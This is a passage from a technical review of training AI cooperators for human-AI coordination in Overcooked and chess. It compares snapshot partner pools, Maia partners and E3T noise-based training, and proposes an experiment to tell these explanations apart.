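An agent built for a stronger partner was still slightly better than Leela with a weaker one, but the reverse wasn't always true. The researchers suggest that agents built for Maia 1100 played risky moves that worked only if the opposing Maia blundered, and Maia 1900 blundered less often. A cooperator that practises only with beginners might likewise learn habits that hurt it with better players, which is a reason to keep experts in the pool.

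The Stockfish result suggests that practice with snapshots may not carry over to people. The teammate was as weak as Maia 1100 but in a different way, and the agents' advantage became a disadvantage. The problem may be less serious in a kitchen, because fetching a missing onion helps regardless of why it was missing, whereas chess agents try to anticipate the exact move a weak player will make. Smaller differences in style also did less harm. The expector scored a median of 53.3 percent with models of 23 individual people when it used the ordinary Maia closest to each person's rating. No people played in these experiments.

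### Judging the partner's skill

In the worked example, a range of skill is useful only if the cooperator can tell its partners apart. Zhang and colleagues used a classifier to show that the memory of a cooperator trained with snapshots contains information about its partner's stage of training. They then applied the classifier to games with people. Those it classed as late-stage partners reported more experience of Overcooked on average than the others. The link was loose, as expected from a single five-point rating of how well people knew the game.

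The classifier might also have learned to recognise individual partners rather than skill in general. The training pool had only 18 snapshots, and Zhang and colleagues don't say whether they tested the classifier only on partners it hadn't been trained on. The link to people's experience is somewhat reassuring, because the classifier's training data didn't include those people.

A cooperator may also store information without using it. To see whether this one acts on its partner's skill, the researchers collected 8,000 games with partners at each stage and picked out states of the kitchen that came up more than ten times with all three. For each state $s$, they calculated

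$$I(s)=\frac{1}{3}\sum_{z}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s,z),\,\bar{\pi}(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

where $z$ is the partner's stage (early, middle or late), $\pi(\cdot\mid s,z)$ is how the cooperator acts in that state with partners at that stage, and $\bar{\pi}$ is the average over the three stages. This is zero if the cooperator treats all partners alike and reaches its maximum, $\ln 3$, if it always chooses a different action at each stage. For all eight cooperators and in all five kitchens, the average was higher than it would be if the stage labels were random.

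One example closely resembles the choice between specialist and generalist. In Coordination Ring, the cooperator is holding an onion, the upper pot needs one more onion, and the nearer pot needs two. With a late-stage partner, the cooperator usually drops the onion in the nearer pot, presumably because the partner will bring another. With an early-stage partner, it tends to go to the upper pot so that at least one soup starts cooking. In Cramped Room, another cooperator is more likely to step away from an early-stage partner.

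This is the best evidence that practice with snapshots can teach an agent to adjust to skill, but it is still a correlation. The cooperator's memory also holds its own recent movements, which differ between games with weak and strong partners, so it might go to the upper pot because of the route it has been taking and not because it has judged its partner. The researchers could test this by saving the cooperator's memory from a game with a weak partner and loading it when the same state comes up with a strong one. If the cooperator then does more of the work itself, something in its memory is causing the change. If it does so even when its route in the saved game matched its route in the current one, a judgement of the partner's skill is the likely cause.

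It is also unclear how much this ability adds to the score, since agents trained by self-play across many kitchens can do well with people without showing any sign of it.

### Would random noise do as well?

If weak partners help mainly by making mistakes, one could add random mistakes to a good partner and save the cost of a pool. Yan, Guo and colleagues, in *An Efficient End-to-End Training Approach for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, proposed a method of this kind in 2023, called E3T. The cooperator practises with a copy of itself that sometimes acts at random. If $\pi_c$ is the cooperator's policy and $\pi_r$ gives every action the same probability, the partner's policy is

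$$\pi_p=\epsilon\,\pi_r+(1-\epsilon)\,\pi_c$$

With $\epsilon=0.5$, the partner acts at random in half of all steps. E3T also has a network that predicts the partner's next action from its last five actions, and the cooperator uses this prediction to choose its action.

The table gives average scores with the human proxy over the five standard kitchens and the hours needed to train one agent.

| Method | Score with human proxy | Training time (hours) |
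| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-play | 65.8 | 0.5 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 71.7 | 7.6 |
| Maximum entropy training | 89.7 | 17.9 |
| E3T | 114.1 | 1.9 |

E3T does save time, but the Fictitious Co-Play agent in this comparison was weak. Yan and colleagues got it from Yang Li, first author of the COLE study, whose versions of the older methods had also scored lower than other researchers' versions. In Coordination Ring, E3T scored about 143 with the proxy, while the Fictitious Co-Play cooperator that Yu and colleagues trained averaged about 161 with the same kind of proxy. So training with noise can beat training with a poor snapshot pool, but there is no good evidence that it beats training with a good one.

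E3T's advantage came from its prediction network as well as from noise. Yan and colleagues tested each part separately by adding it to self-play. Noise alone improved scores with unfamiliar partners in four of the five kitchens, and the prediction network alone improved them in all five. Using both gave the highest average score. The two parts may also support each other, since the network predicted the human proxy's actions correctly about 55 percent of the time when the cooperator had trained with noise and 40 percent when it hadn't.

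A football game with three cooperating players is a cleaner test because the researchers used only noise. Teams trained by self-play scored a goal in 79 percent of attempts with their training partners and 7 percent with players from other training runs. With noise, the figures were 76 and 49 percent. The test had only three training runs per method, but it suggests that random mistakes can prevent much of the drop in scoring that self-play teams show with unfamiliar partners.

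Noise did harm in Forced Coordination, the one kitchen where adding it to self-play lowered the score, and Yan and colleagues set it to zero there. In the other kitchens they tested, some noise helped but too much hurt. Yan and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a cooperator trained with noise can lose when its partner stops making random mistakes:

$$\frac{4\alpha\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

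where $\alpha$ is the largest reward in a single step and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which gives later rewards less weight. For a soup worth 20 points and a common discount factor of 0.99, the total return can't exceed 2,000. The formula then gives a limit below 2,000 only if the partner acts at random in fewer than one step in 400. With half of all steps random, it guarantees nothing.

Random mistakes are also a poor imitation of a weak partner. If half of a cook's actions are random, its random steps forwards and backwards roughly cancel out, so it walks down a corridor at half speed, but it still gets to the end and does every job. At each step it has a 42 percent chance of not doing what it intended, so the chance of this happening ten times in a row, which takes two seconds in the human games, is about 0.02 percent. A half-trained cook, however, may never serve soup, and a person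 may stop to read the screen for much longer than two seconds.

A noisy copy's skill also stays the same from one game to the next, except as the cooperator improves. In the worked example, it would be like a pool where every partner has the same $p$. Training with such a pool can produce a generalist but gives it no reason to judge how skilled each partner is.

Some results suggest that cooperators learn more from partners with lasting weaknesses than from partners with random ones. In the game with four goals, E3T scored 131 with strangers, compared with 236 for Fictitious Co-Play and 957 for state blocking. State blocking also uses E3T's random actions and prediction network, so most of its advantage over E3T must come from the partners' specific weaknesses. This fits Laidlaw and Dragan's results with partners that have consistent habits.

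The human study doesn't settle the comparison with snapshots. Twenty people played 600 one-minute games in total with E3T and maximum entropy agents. They scored higher with E3T on average, and more of them preferred it. Yan and colleagues took the human scores for Fictitious Co-Play from earlier work, so no participant played with both E3T and Fictitious Co-Play agents.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

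Researchers could separate these explanations by training several cooperators that differ only in how they practise. All would practise with partners from the same 32 self-play runs.

| Practice | What it offers the cooperator |
| --- | --- |
| Finished partners, with games that start from situations saved from games with snapshots | More situations |
| Finished partners that skip one job for a whole game, chosen at random | Undone jobs and the situations they cause |
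| Finished partners with enough random actions to score as badly as half-trained ones | More situations and slow partners |
| The 32 half-trained snapshots only | Weak partners without a planned range of skill |
| All 96 snapshots | Everything above and a wide range of skill |

Following the worked example, the last two rows compare the full pool with a pool of only half-trained snapshots, which has about the same average skill but much less variety. If the cooperators trained with each pool did equally well, the range of skill would probably add little. If the one trained with the full pool did better, it would seem to be adapting to its partners, though the researchers would still need to check that the full pool hadn't simply shown it more situations.

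The cooperators should play with people and with artificial partners that change during a game. For example, a partner might fill the pot for the first half and then stop. A cooperator that judges its partner's skill as it plays should take over filling the pot within a few seconds, and hand the job back if the partner starts again. A generalist would also fill the empty pot, but would keep carrying onions after its partner started again.

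The answer would affect how much training a cooperator needs. If saved situations are enough, a few partners might supply them. If random actions are enough, the cooperator doesn't need a trained pool. If the range of skill matters, snapshots still provide it with little extra training.
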